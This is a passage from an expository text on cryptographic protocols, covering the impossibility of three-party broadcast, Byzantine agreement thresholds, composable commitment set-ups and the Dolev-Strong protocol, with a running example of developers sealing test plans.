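We get each line by treating the ring as an attack by a different party. If A cheats, it runs both copies of f_A, and security means that some simulator s_A could have achieved the same effect with access to r alone. If B cheats, it runs f_B and the copy A0. If C cheats, it runs f_C and the copy A1.

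To rule out broadcast, let r be an ideal broadcast with A as the sender, and give 0 to A0 and 1 to A1. (Broadbent and Karvonen make B the sender, but the argument is the same.) By the first line, B and C receive the same value, because an ideal broadcast ensures this whatever s_A puts in. In the second line A1 is an honest sender, so C receives 1, and in the third A0 is an honest sender, so B receives 0.

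Matt and colleagues ruled out broadcast directly, whereas this equation can be tested on any other three-party task. Unlike the two-party version, it doesn't use bent wires, so the proof covers channels with delays from the start.

### Why secrets shared by two parties do not help

Broadbent and Karvonen's theorem holds for anything that each pair of parties might share beforehand, not only for channels. Three parties therefore cannot build broadcast even if each pair has a secret key that the third party does not know, although such keys would stop C from imitating A on the line to B.

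But in the hexagon argument, C talks to A and B as itself, using the key it shares with each, and never imitates A on the line to B. The other keys are for connections among the machines C runs by itself, such as the one between A1 and B1, so C can make them up. B can't check those keys because it had no part in them. So A, B and C would still be unable to broadcast, however many secret keys they exchanged in pairs.

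A public-key directory shared by all three parties is a different kind of resource from pairwise channels. Suppose A signs its digest, and B and C hold the same public key for checking A's signature. To mislead B, C now has to run a copy of A that signs the value 1. C cannot do this without A's private key, so the impossibility argument no longer applies.

Katz stresses that everybody must hold the same public key for A. It would not be enough for A to e-mail its key to B and C at the start, because C could make up a key, sign the value 1 with it, and tell B that the key came from A. B would not know whether C had invented the key or A had sent out two different ones. This is the same problem as before, with keys in place of digests, because distributing a public key reliably is itself a broadcast. Signatures solve the problem only if somebody has already made sure that everyone has the same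 directory of public keys.

### How often a randomised protocol must fail

So far the programs have followed fixed rules. They could also toss coins, so that a cheater cannot predict what the honest parties will do. A broadcast that failed once in a billion runs would be reliable enough for developers.

The ring shows that nothing close to this is possible. Let ε be the largest probability with which any cheater can make the protocol break one of its guarantees. The simulated machines toss their own coins just as honest parties would, so each honest pair behaves in the hexagon with the same probabilities as in the corresponding real run. Hence

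- Pr[B0 fails to output 0] ≤ ε,
- Pr[C1 fails to output 1] ≤ ε,
- Pr[B0 and C1 fail to output the same value] ≤ ε.

At least one of these failures happens in every run of the hexagon, so by the union bound their three probabilities add up to at least 1. This gives 3ε ≥ 1, so ε ≥ 1/3. In any protocol, at least one of A, B and C can therefore cause a failure in at least a third of runs.

A, B and C cannot reduce the error by running the protocol a hundred times and taking the most common result, because the hundred runs together are another three-party protocol and the bound applies to it too. The same calculation with Broadbent and Karvonen's equation gives an error of at least 1/3 for composable broadcast, twice the lower bound they derived with diagrams for composable commitment.

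Allowing the receivers to answer "don't know" does not help either. Decentralized Thoughts' *Crusader Agreement with ≤1/3 error is impossible for n≤3f* (2021) describes a task in which every party starts with a bit and may output 0, 1 or a blank. If all honest parties start with the same bit, they must all output it. Otherwise, they may output anything as long as no honest party outputs 0 while another outputs 1. Even this is impossible for three parties with an error below 1/3. In the hexagon for broadcast, B0 cannot answer "don't know", because its A might be honest, and C could then block A's announcement by lying about it. C1 cannot answer "don't know" for the same reason, so the two output opposite values.

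The exact limit depends on what a cheater sees before it has to act. Graham and Yao (1989), in *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements*, report an unpublished result by Karlin and Yao for the case in which everyone sends its messages for a round simultaneously. There the best possible protocol for three parties succeeds with probability 2/3, so the union bound cannot be improved. Graham and Yao themselves studied a cheater who can wait for the honest parties' messages before sending its own. This seems closer to the situation of developers exchanging e-mails before a deadline. The best possible probability of success is then

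φ = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618,

the reciprocal of the golden ratio. They give a protocol that achieves it:

1. A sends its bit to B and C.
2. B adopts the bit it received with probability φ, and otherwise adopts the opposite bit. It tells C which bit it has adopted.
3. If A and B sent C the same bit, C adopts it. If they sent different bits, C adopts A's with probability φ and B's otherwise.

Suppose A cheats by sending 0 to B and 1 to C. B and C end up with different bits only if B sticks with 0 and C then sticks with 1, which happens with probability φ² ≈ 0.382. If A is honest and B lies to C, C ends up with the wrong bit with probability 1 − φ. If C is the cheater instead, B ends up with the wrong bit with the same probability. The protocol uses the golden ratio because φ² = 1 − φ, which gives every kind of cheater the same chance of success.

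This protocol is impractical because B deliberately ignores A's bit 38% of the time, even when all three parties are honest. But if B ignored it less often, a cheating A could more easily make B and C disagree.

### More than three parties

With four developers, broadcast works even if one of them cheats. Pease and colleagues give a two-round protocol. In the first round, A sends its digest to B, C and D. In the second, B, C and D tell each other what they received. Each then has three reports of A's digest, one from A and two from the other receivers, and adopts the value that appears at least twice. If all three differ, it records a blank.

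If A is honest, at most one receiver is lying. Every honest receiver therefore gets the correct digest from A and at least one other receiver, which is a majority of its three reports. If A is the cheater, B, C and D are all honest, so they end up with the same three reports and draw the same conclusion. This works even if B never learns who cheated.

Let n be the number of parties and f the largest number that may be dishonest. Pease and colleagues proved that a protocol exists if and only if n > 3f. Lamport and colleagues state the same condition in a story about generals, more than two-thirds of whom must be loyal. Three developers therefore cannot tolerate any cheaters. Four, five or six can tolerate one, and seven can tolerate two.

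The impossibility half of this result follows from the three-party case. Suppose a six-party protocol tolerated two cheaters. Developers A, B and C could each run two of the six programs. A single cheating developer would control only two programs, which the protocol tolerates, so A, B and C would have a working broadcast among themselves. This is impossible by the hexagon argument. The same grouping works whenever n is at least 3 and at most 3f, because the n parties can then be split into three groups of at most f each.

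When broadcast is possible, the protocol by Pease and colleagues needs f + 1 rounds. Graham and Yao cite a proof by Fischer and Lynch that no protocol can always finish in fewer. Katz describes a later protocol with f + 1 phases, in which a different party acts as "king" each time. Parties that see overwhelming support for their current value keep it, and the others adopt the king's. At least one of the f + 1 kings must be honest, and once an honest king has brought everyone to the same value, later kings cannot change it.

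Randomness can make large protocols faster, but it does not change the threshold. *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) considers an attacker who sees everything and has unlimited computing power. Against this attacker, n > 3f remains necessary even if the protocol is randomised and the attacker must choose in advance which parties to corrupt. When the attacker must choose in advance, randomised protocols can finish in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of n, provided that the share of cheaters stays slightly below a third. A handful of developers who can allow a day for each round would gain too little from this speedup to justify using randomness.

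Graham and Yao also studied the case far beyond the threshold, in a restricted model where each receiver announces a single bit that everyone hears. According to their formula, for large n the probability of success is below one half if more than about 72% of the parties may be dishonest, and tends to zero as that share approaches 100%.

Broadbent and Karvonen leave open whether diagrams can yield general impossibility results for n parties with only pairwise channels. The grouping argument already gives the threshold for broadcast, but their three-party equation still lacks a counterpart for larger groups that could be used to test other tasks in the same way.

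## What makes composable commitment possible

Extra parties also make composable commitment possible, as do several other remedies. All of them must give the simulator an advantage that no cheating party has in a real run. The simulator needs it to read a dishonest committer's sealed bit and to open its own fake commitments as either 0 or 1.

### A common reference string

Both parties receive a common reference string, drawn from a known distribution, before the protocol starts. In the ideal version of the task, a trusted party holds the sealed bit and there is no string, so the simulator may make up the one it shows to the environment, as long as it can't be told from a real one. In the impossibility proof, B read A's bit by running a copy of the simulator. That attack now fails because the copy can only read commitments made with a string it generated itself, and A uses the real one.

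Canetti and Fischlin adapt Naor's commitment, in which the receiver chooses a string σ and the committer sends either G(s) or G(s) ⊕ σ, for a generator G and seed s. In their one-time scheme, σ comes from the reference string instead, and G has a trapdoor.

The trapdoor comes from a function f that rearranges the n-bit strings. Anyone can compute f, but only someone with a secret key can reverse it. The generator applies f to a seed r 3n times and outputs the end result, plus one bit for each step on the way:

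G(r) = ( f^(3n)(r), h(f^(3n−1)(r)), …, h(f(r)), h(r) ).

Here f^(3n) means applying f 3n times, and h(x) is a single bit that nobody can predict from f(x) much better than by guessing. The output has 4n bits and looks random to anyone without the secret key. Anyone with the key can take the first n bits, run f backwards 3n times to get r, and check whether the other bits match.

The reference string consists of 4n random bits σ and the public keys of two such generators, G₀ and G₁.

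1. To commit to 0, the committer picks a random r and sends y = G₀(r). To commit to 1, it sends y = G₁(r) ⊕ σ.
2. To open, it reveals the bit and r, and the receiver repeats the calculation.

The simulator keeps the secret key of G₀ when it generates the string. It also picks two seeds, r₀ and r₁, and sets σ = G₀(r₀) ⊕ G₁(r₁), which looks as random as a real σ.

This lets it send the commitment y = G₀(r₀) and then open y to 0 by revealing r₀ or to 1 by revealing r₁. The opening to 1 works because G₁(r₁) ⊕ σ = G₀(r₀) = y.

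To read a dishonest committer's bit, the simulator uses the secret key to check whether y is an output of G₀. If it is, the bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. This can fail only if y is an output of G₀ and y ⊕ σ is an output of G₁. For a random σ, the chance that any such y exists is at most 2^(−2n), by the same counting argument as for Naor's scheme. But the planted σ does allow such a y, namely the simulator's own, so the full proof needs a subtler argument, as Canetti and Fischlin note.

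The scheme uses a fresh part of the reference string for each committed bit. If f works on 2,048-bit numbers, a common size for RSA keys, σ takes a kilobyte per bit, so committing to a 1,000-character test plan requires about eight megabytes.

Canetti and Fischlin's other scheme needs only one short string for any number of commitments. The string contains an encryption key and two permutations f₀ and f₁, for which nobody can feasibly find x₀ and x₁ with f₀(x₀) = f₁(x₁). To commit to a bit b, A picks a random x and sends f_b(x) with two ciphertexts. One contains x and the other contains zeros, each together with A's name, and their order depends on b. A later opens only the ciphertext that contains x. The simulator can reverse both permutations, so it finds an x₀ and an x₁ that lead to the same value and encrypts both. It can then open either ciphertext and claim that the other contains only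 zeros. It reads a dishonest committer's bit by decrypting the ciphertexts. B cannot pass off A's commitment as its own, because the ciphertexts contain A's name.

Both schemes require complete trust in whoever makes the string. The maker of the keys for G₀ and G₁ also learns the secret keys and must delete them. If it keeps them, it can read every commitment made with that string. Kidron and Lindell (2011), in *Impossibility Results for Universal Composability in Public-Key Models and with Fixed Inputs*, point out that the maker may only have to eavesdrop to do this, so nobody would notice.

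Developers might prefer to take the string from something that nobody controls, such as stock prices or astronomical measurements. Canetti, in *Treading the Impossible*, a survey of set-ups, warns that the usual proofs fail if the string's distribution is even slightly off. He describes a protocol for imperfect strings in which the parties prove statements of the form "either my claim is true or the reference string has a short description". Strings from an unpredictable source almost never have a short description, but the simulator can make up one that does. The source must be unpredictable enough, and an efficient program must be able to imitate it using a description shorter than the amount of unpredictability. Commitment becomes impossible if any of these conditions fails, and it is hard to see how anyone would check them for the stock market.

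Timing assumptions can also replace the trusted maker of the reference string, much as a channel with a built-in delay makes fair coin flips possible. Canetti cites a protocol that produces the string if messages arrive within a known time and the parties' clocks run at nearly the same speed. These conditions need to hold only while A and B are making the string. After that, the string and the usual hard computational problems are enough to keep a plan sealed for months.

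### Registered keys

Kidron and Lindell proved that a directory of public keys, which developers need anyway to authenticate their messages, is not enough for commitment. Their directory records whatever key a party submits and shows everyone the same entry. Commitment remains impossible even if all parties must register before the first run. It becomes possible if nobody can see any key until all parties have registered, because they can then register random strings and combine them into a reference string.

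Barak, Canetti and colleagues (2004), in *Universally Composable Protocols with Relaxed Set-up Assumptions*, instead let a party register a public key only if the registry has seen the matching secret key. The simulator plays the registry, so it learns dishonest parties' secret keys. In a real run, a dishonest B never sees A's secret key.

Their commitment scheme splits the reference string between the two parties. The encryption key from Canetti and Fischlin's reusable scheme now belongs to the committer, A, and the permutations belong to the receiver, B. A needs its decryption key to stay secret, because anyone who has it can read A's plan. B needs its permutations to be impossible for anyone to reverse, because otherwise A could open its commitment to something else. So each party fully trusts only the registry that holds its own key, and needs the other registry only to reject keys without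 a matching secret. Honest parties never use their secret keys in the protocol, so they can delete them after registering.

A and B could therefore use different registries, perhaps in different countries. If A's registry leaks, B can read A's plan, but developers who registered elsewhere can still commit safely. If A and B don't trust each other's registries, they are back in the plain model. Barak and colleagues show that the protocols they designed keep stand-alone security even then, whereas a bad reference string can destroy both hiding and binding.

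A party can use an ordinary zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a secret key without revealing the key to anyone. This works only if no other protocol exchanges messages with the attacker during the proof, because the simulator has to rewind the party's program to get the key.

### Helper servers

A and B can also build composable commitments with help from servers, as long as most of the servers are honest. The servers have no secrets or results of their own.

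The idea is easiest to see with five servers. A hides a number s in a random quadratic polynomial,

p(x) = s + ux + vx²,

calculated modulo a large prime, and gives server i the value p(i). Any three servers can compute s from their values, whereas two learn nothing about it. The simulator plays all the honest servers, of which there are at least three. If A is dishonest, the simulator receives at least three values and computes s. If A is honest, the simulator has to show the attacker at most two values, and any two values fit every possible s. A real cheat controls too few servers to do either.

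A dishonest A may hand out values that do not fit any quadratic polynomial, so the servers have to check their values against each other. According to Canetti, some known protocols can handle this if fewer than a third of the participants are dishonest, and others tolerate any dishonest minority. The latter assume a broadcast channel. Developers A, B and C have an honest majority if at most one of them cheats, so with a broadcast channel they could do without outside servers. However, they can't build one from pairwise channels.

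If three of the five servers collude, they can read A's number without anyone noticing. If A colludes with them, they can also help A open the commitment to a different number.

### Tamper-proof hardware

In *Universally Composable Multi-Party Computation Using Tamper-Proof Hardware* (2007), Katz has developers A and B each seal a program in a device called a token and give it to the other. The recipient can use the token any number of times but sees only its answers. Katz assumes that whoever builds a token knows its program, so the simulator gets the program inside a dishonest party's token and can rewind it. B cannot rewind A's physical token, which makes fresh random choices every time B uses it.

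In Katz's scheme, A's token and B jointly generate the numbers that A will later use to commit. They do this with two elements, g and h, of the same kind of group as in Pedersen's scheme.

1. The token picks random elements g₁ and h₁ and seals them in an ordinary commitment.
2. B sends two elements g₂ and h₂.
3. The token opens its commitment and signs the products ĝ = g₁·g₂ and ĥ = h₁·h₂.

To commit to a bit b, A picks random exponents s and t and sends

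u = g^s · h^t and v = ĝ^s · ĥ^t · g^b.

If ĝ and ĥ are random, u and v reveal nothing about b. But if ĝ = g^k and ĥ = h^k for some number k, then v = u^k · g^b, and anyone who knows k can divide v by u^k and read the bit. The simulator can arrange this when A is dishonest. It runs the token's program until the program reveals g₁ and h₁, rewinds the program to step 2, and picks g₂ and h₂ so that the products equal g^k and h^k.

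A also sends an ordinary binding commitment to b and proves that both commitments contain the same bit. The proof is deliberately designed so that anyone who knows the k corresponding to B's token can pass it even if the bits differ. Only the simulator can know this k, and it uses it to open its own commitments as either 0 or 1.

In principle, no developer has to trust anyone else's hardware, because each can build its own token or buy one from a vendor it chooses. But A's token must resist tampering while B holds it. If B breaks it open and finds the signing key, B can sign a pair ĝ and ĥ for which it knows k, and then read A's commitments. The scheme also requires that A can't communicate with its token after handing it over. The assumption that A knows its token's program fails if, for example, A has built one of C's tokens into it.

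Katz thinks tokens allow more accountability than a reference string. An independent laboratory could show that a vendor's tokens are not tamper-proof, but it seems impossible to prove that the maker of a reference string has kept the trapdoor. He suggests that several parties could make the string jointly, which is safe if most of them are honest, but everyone would still have to agree on which parties to trust.

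### Random oracles

Cryptographers often model a hash function as a random oracle, a perfectly random function that anyone can query but nobody can compute alone. If the simulator runs the oracle, even the salted hash c = H(r ‖ P) passes the composable test, provided that the input also includes the parties' names and a number for the run. A dishonest A must query the oracle on r ‖ P to produce a c that it can later open, so the simulator reads the plan from the query. To fake a commitment, the simulator sends a random c, waits until it knows P, then picks a salt r and sets H(r ‖ P) to c. A real B can't see A's queries or choose the oracle's answers.

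This remedy requires no trusted party, but it relies on an oracle that does not exist. SHA-256 is a public program that A runs on its own computers, where nobody else can watch A's queries or change the answers.

### When everybody uses the same set-up

The proofs for reference strings and random oracles assume that each protocol has its own string or oracle. In practice, everyone would use the same published string or the same hash function, such as SHA-256. *Universally Composable Security with Global Setup* (Canetti, Dodis and colleagues, 2007) proves that sharing the set-up in this way makes commitment impossible again. The environment can look up the shared string, so the simulator cannot substitute its own. Any simulator that works must therefore be able to read A's bit using the real string, and B can run a copy of that simulator to learn the bit, as in the plain model. The proof covers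 every set-up that only gives out public information, including a random oracle that everybody can query.

Sharing a reference string causes problems. With Canetti and Fischlin's one-time scheme, an attacker can turn one commitment into a related one if two runs use the same string. Proofs also become transferable. Suppose A proves to B in confidence that its sealed plan covers biological weapons. If a trusted party had passed on the result, B could not convince C that the conversation took place. With most zero-knowledge proofs based on a public reference string, B can show C the transcript, which only A or someone with the trapdoor could have produced. Developers who want to publish their proofs may not mind, but the protocol reveals more than the trusted party would.

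A shared set-up can still work if it gives the parties some private information. Registered keys do this, even if each developer registers only one key and uses it for everything. The simulator needs only the secret keys of dishonest parties, who can know them anyway. B cannot use the simulator to read A's bit because that would require A's secret key. The protocol by Barak and colleagues remains secure in this setting if the attacker must choose in advance whom to corrupt, and Canetti and colleagues constructed one that does not need this restriction.

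They also propose an "augmented" reference string. An issuer publishes one short string and gives each party a personal secret key on request, though honest parties never have to ask for theirs. Roughly, a committer who opens a commitment to party B proves that either the value is correct or the committer knows B's key. Someone with B's key can therefore cheat in commitments to B but not in commitments to another party, C. The issuer has to be honest only until the commitment stage is over. This would suit plans that stay sealed for months, because a leak after that stage does no harm. With the older schemes, a leaked trapdoor exposes every commitment made with the string.

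Smart cards that sign any message but never reveal their signing key also work as a shared set-up, according to Canetti's survey, though everyone has to trust the manufacturer. Hazay, Polychroniadou and Venkitasubramaniam found in *Composable security in the tamper-proof hardware model under minimal complexity* that Katz's definition for tokens in general does not fully capture what can happen when many protocols run at once. They reformulated it for shared set-up and constructed secure two-party protocols. Protocols that rely on an honest majority and use no shared set-up are unaffected, since Canetti and colleagues proved that the old and new definitions are equivalent for them.

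A shared random oracle can make composable commitment possible if the model is changed to let the simulator see dishonest parties' queries, even though it can't choose the answers. Canetti, Jain and Scafuro (2014) constructed efficient commitments with such an oracle in *Practical UC security with a Global Random Oracle*. *GUC-Secure Commitments via Random Oracles* (2022) proves that no such scheme can consist of just one message to commit and one to open. This rules out the salted hash, which has that form.

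### Weaker guarantees without set-up

A and B can avoid set-up if they accept a weaker guarantee. One option is to give the simulator more computing time than any real attacker has, so that it can find a dishonest committer's bit by brute force. The proof then shows that an attacker with a huge amount of computing power could do the same harm against the trusted party. This still gives a sealed plan strong protection, because the receipt does not depend on the plan and no amount of computing can extract the plan from it.

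The guarantee is less useful for everything else on the network. If C's signature scheme is secure only against attackers with ordinary computing power, the proof does not rule out that A and B's protocol could help someone forge C's signatures. Canetti, Lin and Pass (2010), in *Adaptive Hardness and Composable Security in the Plain Model from Standard Assumptions*, also note that the guarantee can be lost when protocols are combined.

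Canetti and colleagues use an "angel", an imaginary helper that does certain very hard computations for both the attacker and the simulator. Their angel opens commitments only for the party that made them, so the simulator can read a dishonest committer's bit, but a dishonest receiver gets no help reading an honest committer's bit. This version stays secure when protocols are combined. It needs commitments that stay secret even when the attacker can have other commitments opened, which Canetti and colleagues built from any function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, the number of messages grows with the key length, and the angel is harmless only to some other protocols, such as those with a fixed number of messages.

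*Overcoming Impossibility Results in Composable Security using Interval-Wise Guarantees* (Jost and Maurer, 2020) weakens the requirement in a different way. For hiding, the simulator only has to work until the opening, so it can send a fake commitment that it never has to open. For binding, the commitment must mathematically determine the value, but nobody needs to be able to extract it.

One of their examples needs only a group with a generator g in which a standard problem is hard. To commit to a group element m, A picks random exponents a and b and sends

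(g^a, g^b, m · g^(ab)).

A opens the commitment by revealing a and b. Binding is absolute because the first two elements determine a and b, and hence m. To fake a commitment, the simulator sends three random elements.

The weaker definition still allows B to copy. If A encodes its number of testing hours x as m = g^x, B can multiply the last element by g to commit to one more hour than A, as with Pedersen's scheme. The definition permits this because a dishonest party may commit to a value it doesn't know.

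Jost and Maurer show that their commitments are sufficient for coin flipping. Neither party can bias the coin, though the committer can still quit the protocol after seeing the result. But A and B cannot use the coin flips as a reference string, which would have given them full composable commitment.

| Remedy | Trusted party or assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Reference string for one protocol | Whoever makes the string | Composable commitment |
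| Reference string shared by all protocols | Whoever makes the string | No composable commitment |
| Ordinary public-key directory | Whoever runs the directory | No composable commitment |
| Registry that checks secret keys | Own registry fully, others only to check keys | Composable, even if all protocols share the keys |
| Augmented reference string | Issuer, until the commitment stage is over | Composable, even if all protocols share the string |
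| Helper servers | More than half of the servers | Composable |
| Sealed tokens | Own token stays sealed; builders know their programs | Composable |
| Random oracle for one protocol | Hash function behaves like a random oracle | Composable, including the salted hash |
| Shared random oracle with visible queries | Same, and the simulator sees cheats' queries | Composable, but not with only two messages |
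| Simulator with extra computing time | No trusted party | Weaker protection for other protocols; may fail in combination |
| Simulator with an angel | No trusted party | Survives combination; protects only some other protocols |
| Interval-wise guarantees | No trusted party | Hiding until the opening, and binding; copying remains possible |

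## What makes broadcast possible, and what it leaves unsolved

An ordinary public-key directory is enough for broadcast, though not for composable commitment. If A, B and C agree on everyone's public keys and every message arrives on time, they can broadcast in two rounds even if one of them cheats. Dolev and Strong published the protocol in 1983, and it works for any number of parties, however many of them cheat.

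### The Dolev-Strong protocol

In round one, A signs its digest and sends it to B and C. In round two, B and C each add their own signature to what they received and send it to the other. A receiver that ends up with exactly one value signed by A outputs that value. If it has several or none, it outputs a default that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as "A has not submitted a plan".

Suppose A signs 0 for B and 1 for C. After round two, B and C both hold A's signature on both values, so both output the default. They can also prove to outsiders that A cheated, because only someone with A's private key could have produced both signatures.

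Now suppose A is honest and signs 0. To frame A, C would need a 1 with A's signature, which C can't make. If C stays silent in round two, B still outputs the 0 it received from A.

The receivers' signatures prevent a trick that Decentralized Thoughts (2019) describes. A sends nothing in round one, then sends B a signed 0 just before round two ends. B now has a value that C lacks, and no time left to tell C. So in round two, a receiver accepts a value only if the other receiver has also signed it. If C's signature is on the 0, an honest C has already seen it.

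If up to f parties cheat, the protocol takes f + 1 rounds. In round k, a receiver accepts a value only if it carries k different signatures, starting with the sender's. An honest receiver that accepts a new value before the last round adds its signature and sends the value to everyone else, so the other honest receivers accept it by the next round. A value that a receiver first accepts in the last round carries f + 1 signatures, so at least one comes from an honest party, which has already sent the value to everyone else. All honest receivers therefore finish with the same set of values.

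Stopping a round early would break this. Suppose two of four developers, A and D, cheat. If the protocol has only two rounds, A and D can both sign a 1 and send it to B at the end of round two. B then outputs 1, while C has seen nothing and outputs the default. A third round would give B time to tell C.

Dolev and Strong proved that signatures do not lower the minimum of f + 1 rounds. Randomised protocols can do better on average. The protocol in *Expected Constant Round Byzantine Broadcast under Dishonest Majority* (Wan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) takes an expected number of rounds that grows at most in proportion to (n/(n − f))², where n is the number of parties. If half of them are honest, this bound does not depend on the size of the group. The protocol requires a trusted set-up and assumes a somewhat weaker attacker. Three developers have little use for it, because two rounds are always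 enough for them. If one is dishonest, f + 1 is two, and if two are dishonest, only one honest party is left, which Roughgarden points out makes agreement trivial.

Each signature should also cover a number that identifies the run. Otherwise C could force the default by presenting the digest that A signed for last year's agreement as a second value. Hirt and Zikas's *Adaptively Secure Broadcast* cites a proof by Lindell, Lysyanskaya and Rabin that without such numbers, broadcasts running at the same time work only if fewer than a third of the parties cheat, even with signatures.

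The protocol gives weaker assurance to someone who was offline while it ran. B knows whether a message reached it before the deadline, but a regulator who sees the message a month later does not. The regulator can ask all three developers what A broadcast and accept the majority answer, which is correct if at most one of them is lying.

### Why the hexagon proof no longer works

With a public-key directory, the hexagon proof fails because a cheater can't sign for the other parties. Roughgarden shows that a dishonest A can run A0 and A1, which use its own key, but not B1 and C0, which have to sign as B and C.

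The ring of four, which has no spare copies of B and C, shows more clearly that A's key is the one that matters. A dishonest A can still run both copies of itself, so B and C must output the same value. But a dishonest B or C can't run a copy of A without A's key, so validity no longer forces B to output 0 and C to output 1. Both can output the default, which removes the contradiction.

This suggests that only the sender needs a key. *Byzantine Consensus in the Partially Authenticated Setting* (Lenzen, Loss and colleagues, 2026) studies groups in which only some parties have registered keys, and its results confirm this for three parties and one cheat. B and C can forward A's signed digest without signing it themselves, provided they ignore anything A sends them after round one. If B and C have registered keys but A does not, A cannot broadcast reliably. In the running example every developer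 announces a digest, so all three need keys.

For larger groups with a registered sender, Lenzen and colleagues give a protocol that tolerates t cheats whenever 3t < n + 2s, where n is the number of parties and s is the number who have registered. Seven developers could tolerate two cheats without any keys, and could tolerate four if the sender and two others have registered.

The developers have to distribute their keys reliably only once. They could meet in person and read out the digests of their public keys, then use those keys for every later announcement. However, anyone who steals A's private key can sign a second digest and force the default whenever A is the sender.

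### Other ways to get broadcast

The developers don't need keys if they find a fourth participant, D. If they trust D completely, A can send its digest to D, which passes it on to B and C. But they don't have to trust D more than each other, because the two-round majority vote among four parties works whichever one of them cheats, as long as no more than one does and messages arrive on time.

Another option is a channel that reaches two receivers at once. *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* points out that sending conflicting messages takes three parties, one who lies and two who hear different things. For A, B and C, a channel that prevents this is already a broadcast channel. For example, A could read its digest aloud while B and C sit at the same table.

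Fitzi and Maurer proved in 2000 that if every three members of a larger group share such a channel, the whole group can broadcast if and only if fewer than half of its members cheat. With pairwise channels alone, fewer than a third can cheat. Five developers who could hold reliable three-way meetings could therefore tolerate two cheats instead of one, without any keys.

A public bulletin board also works if everybody sees the same entries and nobody can remove or block them. A posts its digest, and B and C read it. But if a single company runs the board, it can show B one version and C another, so the developers now have to trust that company instead of A. They can reduce the risk by having the company sign each version of the board and then comparing the versions they received. Two conflicting signed versions would prove that the company had cheated.

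A ledger that many machines maintain together doesn't depend on one operator, but the machines need a way to agree on its entries. Roughgarden shows how to build such a ledger from broadcast. The machines take turns as leader, and each leader broadcasts the new entries it has received. Every honest machine adds the same entries in the same order, and every entry that reaches an honest machine is eventually added. Developers who use such a ledger rely on someone else's solution to the broadcast problem and on its assumptions about keys, delays and honest participants.

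Bitcoin needs no directory of keys, because participants have to spend computing power to add entries. According to *Completeness Theorems for Adaptively Secure Broadcast* (Cohen, Garay and Zikas, 2023), this approach can tolerate any dishonest minority, as long as the honest participants have more computing power than the attacker. Even Bitcoin assumes some set-up, since its users had to trust that its designers hadn't computed the first block in advance. Roughgarden warns that during a long network outage, every blockchain must either stop adding entries or stop guaranteeing that everyone sees the same ones, so a developer with a deadline should post its digest early.

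### Letting honest parties give up

A, B and C can broadcast without keys, a fourth party or a special channel if they accept that a dishonest party can stop the protocol. In the simplest version, A sends its digest to B and C, who tell each other what they received. Each aborts if the digest it received from A differs from the one the other reports. If B and C are honest and both accept a digest, they accept the same one. But a dishonest C can make B abort by lying about what A sent.

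With more receivers, some honest parties may abort while others accept. Goldwasser and Lindell showed in 2002 that this weak broadcast still lets a group compute a joint result without accepting a wrong one, however many members cheat. The group has to give up the guarantee that either everyone gets the result or everyone aborts.

Detectable broadcast restores agreement about whether to abort. The honest parties either all accept the same value or all abort, and the broadcast succeeds if nobody cheats. Fitzi, Gottesman and colleagues described such protocols in 2002. The three developers could proceed as follows.

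1. Each developer creates a pair of keys and sends the public key to the other two.
2. Each sends the others a list of all the public keys it has received, and everyone compares the lists.
3. Each uses the Dolev-Strong protocol to announce whether the lists matched. They continue only if all three announcements are "yes".

If an honest developer saw a mismatch, its "no" reaches the other honest developers, because it gave everyone the same public key. If no honest developer saw a mismatch, they all hold the same keys, so the Dolev-Strong protocol works and they receive the same three announcements. In either case, the honest developers agree on whether to continue. If they continue, they have a directory they can use for later broadcasts.

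This doesn't contradict the hexagon proof, because validity now applies only if all three developers are honest, so B0 and C1 can both abort. The protocol assumes secure signatures and timely messages, but it doesn't require the parties to agree on keys beforehand.

This may well be enough for three companies that know each other. A cheater can block the exchange of keys, but everyone will notice, and the developers can then meet and exchange keys in person. Thousands of anonymous machines can't do that, so a protocol that any one of them can stop would be almost useless to them.

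### Attackers who take over parties during the run

So far, each party has been honest or dishonest from the start. An attacker could also watch the protocol run before choosing whom to take over, for example by breaking into a developer's computers or bribing an employee. Hirt and Zikas showed in 2010 that letting the attacker choose during the protocol makes a surprising difference.

Broadcast has been compared to a megaphone. An attacker can hear what A says through it, and can take over A and speak in its place. But everyone else hears A's message when the attacker does, so it is then too late to change it. Most broadcast protocols don't work this way, because A begins by sending its message to the others one at a time. If the attacker already controls B, and B receives the message first, the attacker can read it and then decide whether to take over A and send something else to C. The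 broadcast still satisfies agreement and validity, because A counts as dishonest once the attacker controls it.

Hirt and Zikas imagine ten players who take turns announcing a random bit. An attacker who can control three of them wants every bit to be 1. With a megaphone, the attacker succeeds only if all seven honest players pick 1, which has a probability of 1/128, or about 0.8%. With an ordinary broadcast protocol, the attacker can use one player to listen and take over up to two others, each only when that player is about to announce a 0. The attacker then succeeds if at most two of the other nine pick 0, which has a probability of 46/512, or about 9%.

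Hirt and Zikas proved that no protocol can behave like a megaphone if such an attacker may end up controlling more than half of the parties, even with a public-key directory. Every protocol has a moment when the attacker has learned something about the message before controlling the sender, and can still take over the sender and change the message. If the attacker can control at most half of the parties, the sender can prevent this by first splitting its message into secret shares that reveal nothing individually, which the parties then put together in public. For three developers, the limit therefore matters only if the attacker can control two of them.

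*Adaptively Secure Broadcast, Revisited* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2011) argues that this picture is too pessimistic. The attacker has to take over A after A's message reaches B but before it reaches C, which would require a very fast attacker or a very slow network. The paper shows that if all the messages a party sends in a round arrive together, broadcast is possible with a public-key directory, however many parties cheat.

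The Dolev-Strong protocol still fails under this assumption. The attacker can read A's digest in round one, steal A's private key, and sign a second digest in round two, which forces everyone to output the default. Garay and colleagues therefore have the sender broadcast a commitment to its message and open it only after everyone has agreed on the commitment. An attacker that takes over the sender before the opening does so without knowing the message.

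Garay and colleagues do this without a composable commitment or the set-up that comes with it. They use a commitment that is binding only if the sender was honest when making it. This is enough because a sender that was dishonest from the start may choose any message anyway. The simulator can act as a dishonest sender and open its commitment to whatever the message turns out to be.

Developers A, B and C would already have some of this protection because they would be broadcasting salted digests. An intruder at B who sees A's digest learns almost nothing about the test plan, and so has little basis for deciding whether to sabotage A. This is an inference from the design by Garay and colleagues, and it holds only until A opens its commitment.

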